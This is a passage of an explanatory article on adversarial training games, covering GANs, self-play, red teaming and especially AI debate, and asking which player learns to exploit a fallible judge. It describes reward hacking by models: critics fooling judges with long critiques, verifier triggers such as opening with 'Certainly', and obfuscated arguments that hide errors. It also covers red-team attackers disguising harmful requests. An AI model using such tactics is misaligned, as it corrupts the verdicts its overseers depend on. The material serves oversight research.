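# Which Player Learns to Exploit the Referee in Adversarial Training Games

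## Players, referees and what counts as exploiting a referee

In adversarial training, a family of machine-learning methods, two players compete and each learns from whether it won. A referee decides who won, and its decision can be wrong. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, while a weaker language model judged which side had won. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer messages, which the judge tended to favour, and soon won on almost every problem, even when the solution was correct.

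A player is a model that learns from the outcome of the game. The referee is whatever turns play into reward. It may be a rule book, a classifier, a network that learns during the game, or a judge (a language model or human who reads what the players wrote). Ground truth is the correct verdict, which the referee is meant to reach but may miss. In the mathematics experiment, it came from a list of reference answers, which the researchers used to count the judge's mistakes but not to train the debaters.

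Most of these games train their players by reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to make highly rewarded actions more likely. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers self-play, in which the model's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. A game is zero-sum if the players' payoffs always add up to zero, so that one player's gain is the other's loss. If the payoffs always add up to some other fixed number, the game is constant-sum, which doesn't change the players' best strategies. The debate game above is constant-sum because the solution's author receives r, the share of the judge's votes that go to the solution, and the critic receives 1 − r.

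An equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. If u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs and the players use strategies a and b, then u₁(a, b) ≥ u₁(a′, b) for every alternative a′, and u₂(a, b) ≥ u₂(a, b′) for every alternative b′. The referee sets the payoffs, so its mistakes can affect which strategies form an equilibrium. If a judge reliably believes long critiques, writing long critiques can be part of an equilibrium. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), warned that training could also be unsafe before it reaches equilibrium, even if that equilibrium is the one the designers want.

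### Four kinds of game

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the players are two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures. The discriminator receives a mix of generated samples and real ones from a data set, and estimates the probability that each is real. Goodfellow (2016), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, compares the pair to a counterfeiter and the police. Each training step updates both networks at once, the discriminator to better distinguish real samples from generated ones, and the generator to produce samples that the discriminator rates as real. In the simplest version, the generator's loss is minus the discriminator's, which makes the game zero-sum. That version trains poorly because the generator gets almost no signal to learn from when the discriminator gives its samples a probability near zero. The usual fix changes the generator's loss,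 so the game is no longer zero-sum. If both networks have enough capacity, then at equilibrium the generator's samples follow the same distribution as the real data, and the discriminator gives every sample a probability of one half.

The discriminator is both the generator's opponent and its referee, so fooling the opponent also means fooling the referee. This can work because the training program tracks where every sample came from and corrects the discriminator at each step, although the discriminator can still fail.

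In a board game the referee is the rule book, which a program applies to the final position. KataGo learned Go by self-play with this kind of referee, and was the strongest publicly available Go program when Wang, Gleave and colleagues studied it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). A physics simulator can also be the referee, and players can't persuade either kind. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI had simulated teams play hide-and-seek. The hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. The game was not quite zero-sum, because there was also a penalty of 10 for straying too far outside the playing area.

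Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its failures. When this is automated, an attacker writes prompts meant to cause a failure and a defender answers them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, have a single model play both parts. The attacker takes a harmful or innocent request and rewrites it to look like its opposite, and the defender replies. A classifier or a reward model (a network that scores responses) then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal. The attacker scores when the defender produces something harmful or refuses something innocent, and the defender loses the same amount. Training also adds rewards outside this zero-sum scoring for correct formatting and for keeping the original intent of the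 request.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, think the game should not be zero-sum. When the rewards are exactly opposed, an attacker can win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good way of declining. They train two separate models and reward the attacker only for getting the defender to help with a harmful request or deflect an innocent one.

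In debate, two models argue before a judge. The 2018 proposal was intended for human judges supervising systems stronger than themselves. Kenton and colleagues reproduce that gap by using a small language model as the judge, which is frozen, meaning it is not updated while the players train. A proposer (Alice, in their paper) writes a solution, a critic (Bob) argues against it, and the judge votes eight times on whether the proposer's final answer is right. The critic speaks last, except in a longer variant where the proposer adds a rebuttal.

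| | GAN | Self-play under fixed rules | Red teaming | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | Generator and discriminator | A model and copies or earlier versions of itself | Attacker and defender | Proposer and critic |
| Referee | The discriminator | Rule book or simulator | Classifier, reward model or language model judge | Language model or human judge |
| Does the referee learn during the game? | Yes, from true labels | No | Not in the two systems above | Not with a frozen judge |
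| Last mover before the verdict | Generator (the discriminator's answer is the verdict) | Depends on the game | Defender | Critic, or proposer if there is a rebuttal |
| Zero-sum? | In the simplest version | Usually, apart from side penalties | Researchers disagree | Yes, or constant-sum |
| Ground truth to check verdicts? | Yes: the source of every sample | The rules themselves settle who won | Generally none | Only for tasks with an answer key |

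### Beating an opponent and exploiting a referee

A rising win rate can come from better play. In March 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest professionals, by four games to one. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, adds that it beat another champion, Ke Jie, the following year, and that human players now study its games for ideas. AlphaGo was the better player in both matches, and the result under the rules of Go was correct.

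A player can also win by finding one opponent's weak spot. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program only to beat KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman strength, mostly by luring it into losing a large group of stones. Yet the adversary loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. The researchers take this cycle as the mark of an exploited weakness; a program that had simply become very good at Go would beat the amateurs too. Again the referee made no mistake, since the adversary did finish with more points.

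A player exploits the referee when it raises its reward by causing wrong verdicts, as the long-winded critic did. The proposer had solved the problem but still lost. This differs from what happened to KataGo and is worse for training, because a proposer that loses whether it is right or wrong isn't rewarded for being right more often.

Some cases are borderline. An earlier adversary by Wang and colleagues tricked KataGo, when it played without look-ahead search, into ending the game too soon. The scoring rules for computer Go then gave KataGo no credit for territory in which the adversary had left a few stray stones. That verdict was correct under the rules, which KataGo had also trained under, so the adversary exploited KataGo's poor handling of the scoring rather than an error in the scoring. The result looks like an abuse of the rules because human players would normally agree that such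 stones were lost and remove them before counting. Similarly, seekers in hide-and-seek learned to climb onto a box and ride it over the hiders' walls, a move that the simulator allowed and its designers had not foreseen. The seekers did find the hiders, so calling this exploiting the referee means judging the simulator by its designers' intentions, which are a vaguer ground truth than an answer key.

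Reward hacking is the general name for gaining reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes it as doing well by a proxy reward and poorly by the true one. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) credits Skalse and colleagues with the first formal definition: a proxy is unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. Hardly any judge could meet this standard, because a judge fails it by preferring the truly worse of just two strategies. But *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* points out that the existence of such a pair does not show whether the strategy that training produces will be good or bad. A judge may have blind spots that no player ever finds. In a two-player game, each blind spot also favours one of the players, so it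 matters which player finds it.

### Measuring exploitation

One warning sign is that the proposer's reward rises while its accuracy (the share of its answers that are right) stays flat or falls. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained a proposer without a critic. Its reward from the judge kept rising, while its accuracy on problems outside the training set peaked and then declined.

The reward is harder to interpret with two players. Because their payoffs add up to a constant, both can keep changing while the win rate stays flat. If the critic's reward rises, it may be finding more real errors, facing a weaker proposer, or fooling the judge. The judge's verdicts are more informative, so the same researchers define reward hacking in their experiment as a fall in the judge's agreement with the ground truth.

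A judge that accepts or rejects answers can be right in two ways and wrong in two. A confusion table counts all four. Here is one for an invented batch of 100 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct (60) | 54 true positives (TP) | 6 false negatives (FN) |
| Answer is wrong (40) | 8 false positives (FP) | 32 true negatives (TN) |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, FP / (FP + TN), here 8/40 or 20 percent. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, FN / (FN + TP), here 6/60 or 10 percent. Most papers call them the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Each uses only half of the table, as *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making* notes, so neither is much use alone. For example, a judge that accepts everything has a false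 rejection rate of zero.

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) draws on all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

For the table above, this is (54 × 32 − 8 × 6) / √(62 × 60 × 40 × 38), or 1,680 / 2,378, which is about 0.71. A perfect judge scores +1, a judge that is always wrong scores −1, and a coin toss scores 0 on average. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer it to the percentage of correct verdicts, which can be high even for a judge that accepts every answer. If 90 of 100 answers are correct, that judge is right 90 percent of the time. The formula gives zero divided by zero for that judge, and Chicco and Jurman show that 0 is the sensible value to use instead.

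Now suppose that the critic learns to exploit the judge, who then accepts only 24 of the 60 correct answers and 2 of the 40 wrong ones. The false rejection rate rises to 60 percent, the false acceptance rate falls to 5 percent, and the coefficient falls to 0.39. Suppose instead that the proposer learns to exploit the judge, who then accepts 57 of the correct answers and 26 of the wrong ones. The false rejection rate falls to 5 percent, the false acceptance rate rises to 65 percent, and the coefficient is again 0.39. The coefficient reflects the damage equally well in both cases, but only the two error rates show which player caused it.

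The coefficient can also move when nobody has exploited anything. *Mind your prevalence!* writes it in terms of the judge's error rates and the share of cases that are truly positive. With a for the false acceptance rate, b for the false rejection rate and p for the share of answers that are correct,

MCC = (1 − a − b) / √{[1 − b + a(1 − p)/p] × [1 − a + bp/(1 − p)]}

If the judge's error rates stay at the original 20 and 10 percent while the proposer improves from 60 correct answers in 100 to 90, the coefficient drops from 0.71 to 0.56, although the judge is as reliable as before. This probably matters little for Kenton and colleagues, whose proposer went from roughly two thirds correct to a peak of about three quarters under debate. Over that range, the invented judge's coefficient would fall only from 0.70 to 0.68. It could matter a good deal in an experiment where accuracy rises steeply.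 *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* goes further, arguing that the size of the coefficient is hard to interpret in practice and that its merits are perhaps overstated.

All of these figures require ground truth. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics because its answers can be checked. Judgments of harm lack ground truth, and Paulus and colleagues give this as one reason why judges that score safety are hard to verify and open to reward hacking. When a defender's reward climbs in a red-team game, the reward curve looks the same whether the defender has become safer or has found something that the classifier overlooks.

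## How a judge's mistakes favour one player or the other

False acceptances reward the proposer, and false rejections reward the critic. How much either player could gain from these mistakes depends on how often the proposer is right.

### What each player stands to gain

Let a be the proposer's accuracy (in the prevalence formula above, the same letter was an error rate), f the judge's false acceptance rate and n its false rejection rate. The judge accepts a share 1 − n of the correct answers and a share f of the wrong ones, so overall it accepts

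a(1 − n) + (1 − a)f

In a constant-sum debate, this is also the proposer's average reward, and the critic gets the rest. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls the formula the classical misclassification relationship, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a correction based on it that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The following split of the possible gains between the two players is an original derivation, not a published result.

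The judge from the invented batch of 100 answers has f = 0.2 and n = 0.1. If the proposer is right 70 percent of the time (a = 0.7), the judge accepts 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69 percent of answers. If the proposer learned to get every wrong answer accepted, f would rise to 1 and the proposer would gain (1 − a)(1 − f) = 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24, or 24 percentage points. If the critic learned to get every correct answer rejected, n would rise to 1 and the critic would gain a(1 − n) = 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, or 63 points. The last column below gives (1 − a)f, which is how much the critic could gain honestly by exposing the wrong answers that the judge now accepts.

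| Proposer's accuracy | Judge accepts | Proposer's largest gain from false acceptances | Critic's largest gain from false rejections | Critic's largest honest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 64 points | 18 points | 16 points |
| 50% | 55% | 40 points | 45 points | 10 points |
| 70% | 69% | 24 points | 63 points | 6 points |
| 90% | 83% | 8 points | 81 points | 2 points |

As the proposer gets better, it has fewer chances to exploit the judge and the critic has more. The proposer can benefit from false acceptances only when its answers are wrong, while the critic needs correct answers to overturn. With this judge, their chances are equal when the proposer's accuracy is (1 − f) / [(1 − f) + (1 − n)], about 47 percent. A better proposer also leaves the critic fewer real errors to report. Against a weak proposer, the critic can gain about as much from honesty as from exploitation,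 but at 90 percent accuracy it can gain 40 times as much from exploitation.

The proposer's better honest option is to get more answers right. Each extra point of accuracy raises acceptance by 1 − f − n points, here 0.7, so going from 70 percent to perfect accuracy would add 21 points, nearly as many as the 24 from exploitation.

The difference in reward between a correct answer and a wrong one is also 1 − f − n. With n at 0.1, raising f to 0.6 shrinks the difference to 0.3, and if f + n reaches 1, correct answers earn no more than wrong ones. By this measure both errors do equal harm. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, consider false acceptances worse, because these teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while false rejections only withhold reward from good answers. Whether false rejections do more harm than that depends on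 the training method. Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, compare each answer's reward with the average over eight attempts at the same problem. If the judge rejects one correct answer and accepts the other seven, the rejected answer's reward falls below the average and training makes that answer less likely.

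Rogan and Gladen's correction inverts the formula, estimating accuracy as (share accepted − f) / (1 − f − n). It works as long as the error rates stay constant. Suppose the proposer's accuracy stays at 70 percent but it raises f from 0.2 to 0.6. The judge now accepts 81 percent of answers, and anyone still using the old error rates would conclude that accuracy had risen to 87 percent.

### Room to exploit is not ease of learning to exploit

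These gains are upper limits, and a player may fall far short of them. The proposer's limit is highest when the judge has f = 0, but such a judge makes no false acceptances for the proposer to discover and build on. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) uses the same formula to bound the gap between verdicts and truth, but ranks settings by f(1 − a), the false acceptances that exist before training. A low starting rate doesn't guarantee that the rate will stay low. Of three judges that Zhou compared, the strictest accepted 44 percent of wrong answers at first and 93 percent after the model had trained, more than either of the two that started out laxer.

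Whether a player can find the error and use it reliably seems to matter more. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments on verifiers, which are referees that check answers. When the word "python" triggered a false acceptance, the share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6 to 0.6 percent. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3 percent. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the advantage was too small. Luck also plays a part. In an experiment where the model had to discover the judge's errors, training collapsed in five of ten runs, and 88 percent of the false acceptances were for empty answers.

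Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how well a judge will hold up in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a verifier that scored well on such a test but failed during training, while a rule-based verifier remained stable. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) audits flawed verifiers before training and finds that the direction of their errors and which cases they get wrong predict how training will go. This suggests that researchers could sometimes identify the favoured player before training starts.

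Exploiting the judge may also be easier to learn than the task itself. Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems and found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics. They attribute this to the judge's weaknesses being much the same from one question to the next, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This could help either player, but the critic may start with considerable influence over the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports a judge's recall as 0.903 when the critic was right and 0.564 when the critic was wrong. If recall has its usual meaning, the share of correct answers accepted, the judge rejected about 10 percent of correct answers when the critic was right and 44 percent when the critic was wrong.

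### The advantage of moving last

In Kenton and colleagues' early runs, the critic came to dominate, which is consistent with the arithmetic because the proposer was right about two thirds of the time. But the critic also spoke last, which is an advantage in itself.

Write J(x, y) for the probability that the judge accepts answer x after reading critique y. A critic who speaks second reads x and chooses the y that lowers J the most, so the proposer does best to choose the answer with the highest worst case. This is the max-min value. The research group Arcadia Alignment describes idealised debate this way, with the proposer seeking the answer that survives the strongest critique, and approximates it by sampling many answers and many critiques of each. If the critic had to commit first, the proposer could choose the best answer to a known critique, and the result would be the min-max value.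 The two always stand in this order:

max over x of [min over y of J(x, y)] ≤ min over y of [max over x of J(x, y)]

For any answer and any critique, the answer's worst score is no higher than its score against that critique, which is no higher than the best score any answer gets against that critique. Since this holds for every pair, the highest worst score among the answers can't exceed the lowest best score among the critiques. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2018) gives the intuition that moving first in a zero-sum game is never an advantage, because a player who moves second can still make the move it would have made first.

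The gap can be large. Suppose that the proposer has two correct solutions, one short and one long, and the critic has two complaints. The judge tends to fall for the complaint that matches the solution:

| | "Steps are missing" | "The argument is padded" |
|---|---|---|
| Short solution | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Long solution | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the critic moves second, it always picks the matching complaint and the value is 0.2. If the critic must commit first, the proposer picks the solution that the complaint doesn't match and the value is 0.8. Both solutions are correct, so letting the critic move last raises the false rejection rate from 20 to 80 percent, even though the judge, the players and the quality of the mathematics stay the same. If both solutions had been wrong, the same change would have made the verdicts better by helping the critic expose real errors.

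In theory the proposer can protect itself by choosing at random. If it picks each solution half the time and the critic must reply without knowing which came up, the value is 0.5. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter in any finite zero-sum game once players can randomise in this way. In a debate the critic reads the actual solution before replying, so the protection disappears. A rebuttal restores some of it. If the proposer can leave the critique unanswered and the judge doesn't penalise silence, a further turn can't lower the proposer's score under best play. Wells and colleagues suggest another fix, which is to have both players write their final statements at the same time.

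### Other possible causes

The players' rewards may matter as well as move order and accuracy. Wells and colleagues, who also saw a critic mislead the judge, attribute this both to the critic having the last move and to its being rewarded for every rejection but not for honesty. If the rewards are a cause, such a critic should raise the false rejection rate even when it can tell that the answer is correct, and penalising false criticism should lower the rate. Elasky and colleagues' results are compatible with this. Their critic could agree with the proposer, and in the three model pairings where debate helped, it cut false acceptances by 7.3 to 10 points and left false rejections roughly unchanged. However, they did not train that critic, so it had no chance to learn tricks. In red teaming, a defender might similarly learn to refuse everything. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) mixes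 harmless requests into the defender's training, which should lower the reward for doing so.

Skill relative to the judge could matter in two ways. First, a weaker judge should be exploited sooner, whichever player is responsible. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a verifier that agreed with a reference panel 76 to 82 percent of the time with one that agreed 92 percent of the time, and the better one reduced exploitation but did not end it. Second, a critic may need to know something that the judge does not. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped only where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. They had only five pairings, so they treat this as a hypothesis. If they are right, a critic without that advantage can offer little except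 persuasion, so training it should mostly produce false rejections.

A player that learns much faster than its opponent can in effect move second. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, study people who adapt to an algorithm that judges them, such as spammers facing a filter. If the filter retrains every few hours and the spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to write for the filter's next version. Move order need not matter when payoffs are convex for one player and concave for the other, but *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) explains that this guarantee fails in general, and payoffs for neural networks usually lack that shape. The prediction for debate is that the faster-learning player exploits the judge more, even if it speaks first. Slowing only that player's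 learning would test this. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for stability, but for both players at once.

Many of these systems, including that of Liu and colleagues, use one set of weights for both roles. Paulus and colleagues object that this entangles the two objectives and may, for example, produce an attacker that refuses to attack. Kenton and colleagues, who also share weights, concede that the roles may interfere with each other's learning. But sharing weights also makes whatever one role learns about the task or the judge available to the other, which might keep the players evenly matched. If so, separate weights should make it more common for one player to dominate. If interference is the bigger effect, separate weights should instead make both players better at their roles.

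A referee that learns from true labels might correct each mistake soon after a player finds it, so exploitation should be temporary unless a player learns faster than the referee. A frozen judge is, in Zrnic and colleagues' terms, the slowest possible learner, so both players can adapt to its mistakes for as long as training lasts. It also matters whether the referee or the player commits to a strategy first. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a prover that always argues for "yes" and a verifier rewarded for the right answer. It proves that the game has sound equilibria if the verifier commits to its strategy first, before seeing the problem, and allows for the prover's best reply. If the prover commits first, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. A frozen judge also commits first, but nobody chose its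 strategy with these players in mind. A compromise is to keep the judge frozen and train a separate model to detect exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains such an auditor for a frozen reward model, then reduces the reward for responses that look like exploits.

Finally, designers can limit what a player may say. Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, depending on the run, but did not limit the proposer's solution. In the max-min formula, removing some of the critic's options can never lower the proposer's score under best play, so false rejections should fall. But the limit removes honest critiques along with misleading ones, and a critic without enough words to explain a subtle error will let some wrong answers through. If the limit is too tight, false acceptances should rise, and the proposer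 will then be the player who benefits from the judge's mistakes.

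## Proofs that honest debate wins, and the judge they assume

Most theoretical work on debate assumes a judge who makes no mistakes on small questions, and tries to prove that honest players then win arguments about large ones. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two players state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a human then decides who won. A person who would never spot a flaw in an answer might still recognise it once a player points it out, and if the criticism is flawed, the other player can point that out too. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The researchers treat this as an empirical claim that could hold for some questions and judges but not others.

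### A short path through a large argument

Suppose two players debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one player has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, even if some considerations, such as the beaches, never came up. The full case for each destination is a tree in which every argument branches into possible replies, and the debate follows one path through it. Each player picks the branch that suits it best, so a claim that survives has withstood the strongest objection the opponent could find. A player who changes its answer halfway has to lose, because if Alice responds to Bali by switching to Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska.

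Go works in a similar way. The best opening move depends on all the games that could follow, which no amateur can work out. But an amateur can count the score after one game between two strong players, and the result is evidence about their moves.

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them, makes the idea precise. Replace the human judge with H, a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length (polynomial time). On its own, H can settle the class of problems called P. If a player may supply a solution x for H to check, the class grows to NP. With an opponent who replies with y, the answer to question q is yes if

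there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts.

This is the max-min value from the previous section, for a judge who says only yes or no. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can solve any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

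Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes lie below a huge number. Alice states how many are in the whole range and how many are in the lower half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. For a range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, this takes about 100 rounds, while checking every number would take about 10³⁰ tests.

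The theorem assumes players with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, since Bob has to know which half is wrong. It also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, and assumes that the judge applies its rule without error. Real judges make mistakes, and *AI safety via debate* names belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, as a reason to worry. The paper suggests that above some threshold of judging ability, only the players' own abilities limit debate in practice, but it leaves open whether people are above that threshold.

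The judge in their one experiment was a network that could identify only 59.4 percent of handwritten digits from six random pixels. An honest player and a liar, who both saw the whole digit, each named a digit and then took turns revealing six pixels in total. Neither player was trained; a search program chose their moves by testing them on the judge. Even with this poor judge, the honest player won 88.9 percent of the time, or 74.4 percent if the liar didn't have to commit to one false digit in advance. The judge's ordinary errors were fairly scattered, but the liar's wins clustered on two digits. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because players could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest player couldn't show a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. The liar therefore did best where the judge had a consistent weakness and the rules blocked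 the obvious reply.

### Errors that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human players and judges on physics and other questions. They found that a dishonest player could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, which they call the obfuscated arguments problem.

The player starts with an answer to defend, true or not. It picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and argues that the answer follows from the subclaim. Then it defends the subclaim in the same way. After many repetitions, the player is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that it can easily support a false conclusion.

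Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a number that nobody has factored, though a quick test shows that it isn't prime. A dishonest proposer can still argue that it is prime by claiming it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The critic knows that one of these claims is false, but a critic who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number. If the critic guesses, the proposer splits the chosen range again.

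A proposer can win with a wrong answer even if the judge correctly evaluates every claim it examines. Suppose that an argument has three levels, with ten subclaims under each claim, and that just one of the 1,000 claims at the bottom is false. The critic can only guess which one, so it finds the false claim in one debate out of 1,000. In the other 999, the judge correctly accepts a true claim, and the proposer wins.

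Obfuscation favours the proposer here because the critic has to locate the error, so the judge will accept wrong answers. If the critic could win by saying only that there must be an error somewhere, a dishonest critic could say the same about a long and correct argument, and the judge would reject correct answers. Barnes and Christiano point out that the judge sees almost the same thing in both cases: a complicated argument, two players who disagree about how likely it is to contain an error, and individual steps that turn out to be fine.

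This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, which assumed a critic with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that, with realistic players, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough to search for errors or so robust that it would take many errors to overturn it.

One possible solution is to give up recursion and have the proposer write out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that with this approach, for the problems it covers, the player arguing for the correct answer has the higher expected reward even with limited computing power. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the written-out argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

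### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the recursion but no longer requires the critic to find the error. The proposer, called the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The critic, called the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. At the bottom of the recursion, the judge rules on one small claim. The prover gains from a challenge only if it knows in which direction the estimator is wrong, and in an obfuscated argument it doesn't know this.

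The rewards depend on how sensitive the argument is to errors. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In a debate with d levels, the estimator first gives a probability that the answer to the main question is yes. The program draws a yes or a no with that probability, and the prover receives (1/ρ)^(d+1) if the draw matches its own answer. At each level k, counting up from the bottom, the prover also receives

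(1/ρ)^k × s × (v − p)

Here p is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim under discussion. The value of v is 1 if a random draw from the estimator's new probabilities for the subclaims makes the claim true, and 0 if it makes the claim false. The prover sets s to +1 if it thinks p is too low, −1 if too high and 0 if about right. At the bottom, k is 0 and v is the judge's verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The stakes rise towards the bottom so that an estimator that lies early loses more when caught than it gained by lying.

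In an invented one-level debate about whether more than half of 12 studies support a drug, the prover says yes because eight do. To make this conclusion certain to be false, the estimator must suppose that two of the eight are wrong. If it picks the two at random, each of the eight has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. The prover can earn 1/16 for the first draw, and the multipliers are 1/4 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's verdict.

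If the eight studies are sound and the estimator is honest, the prover earns only 1/16. Suppose instead that the estimator denies the conclusion by giving the answer "yes" a probability of zero. To stay consistent, it says that two unspecified studies are wrong, which leaves each of the eight with a 3/4 probability of being right. The prover knows that all eight are sound, so it picks one and says that 3/4 is too low. The judge confirms the study, and the prover earns 1 − 3/4 = 1/4, so the estimator loses four times as much by lying as it would by being honest.

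Now suppose that two of the eight are wrong, and that both players know this but not which two. The correct answer is no, because only six of the 12 studies support the drug. The estimator can give the same probabilities as before. If the prover again picks a study and calls 3/4 too low, it gains 1/4 three times out of four and loses 3/4 otherwise, which averages zero. Calling 3/4 too high also averages zero, so the prover would have done better by admitting that the answer was no, which earns 1/16.

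| Case | First draw | Consistency check | Judge's verdict | Prover's average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, honest estimator | 1/16 | 0 | 0 | 1/16 |
| True answer, estimator denies it | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| False answer, obfuscated argument | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True answer, but only 50 of 99 studies support it; estimator denies it | 0 | 0 | 1/50 | 1/50 |

In the last row, the rewards are the same but the stability assumption fails. One wrong study among the 50 would overturn the majority, so the estimator can say that one of them is wrong and give each a probability of 98 percent. The prover can gain only 1/50 by exposing this, less than the 1/16 that an honest estimator would have lost. The estimator can therefore gain by denying a correct answer when the argument is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation. They say the protocol needs stability to be useful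 but not to be safe, because an honest estimator can still beat a wrong answer when the argument is unstable.

In general, they prove that an honest prover averages at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, provided its argument is stable and it knows the answers to its subclaims. A prover with accuracy a averages at most a/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error term, against a suitable estimator. The first version of the main theorem contained an error because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three researchers who later became coauthors found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead, as in the definition above.

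A serious objection is that the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. It constructs one by gradient descent, but each step needs the true answers, which debate is supposed to provide. The bound on the estimator's size also contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. With 12 subclaims this factor is about 69 billion, so the result is useful only when q is small. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues more broadly that theories of oversight should focus on learning.

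The equilibrium is also unusual because the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator then finds its best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating this equilibrium by updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover. The estimator would then learn faster than the prover, which might lead it to exploit a fallible judge, as discussed in the previous section.

Another objection is that many good arguments are unstable. A mathematical proof, for example, fails if one step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate only the claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

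### Spot checks instead of probabilities

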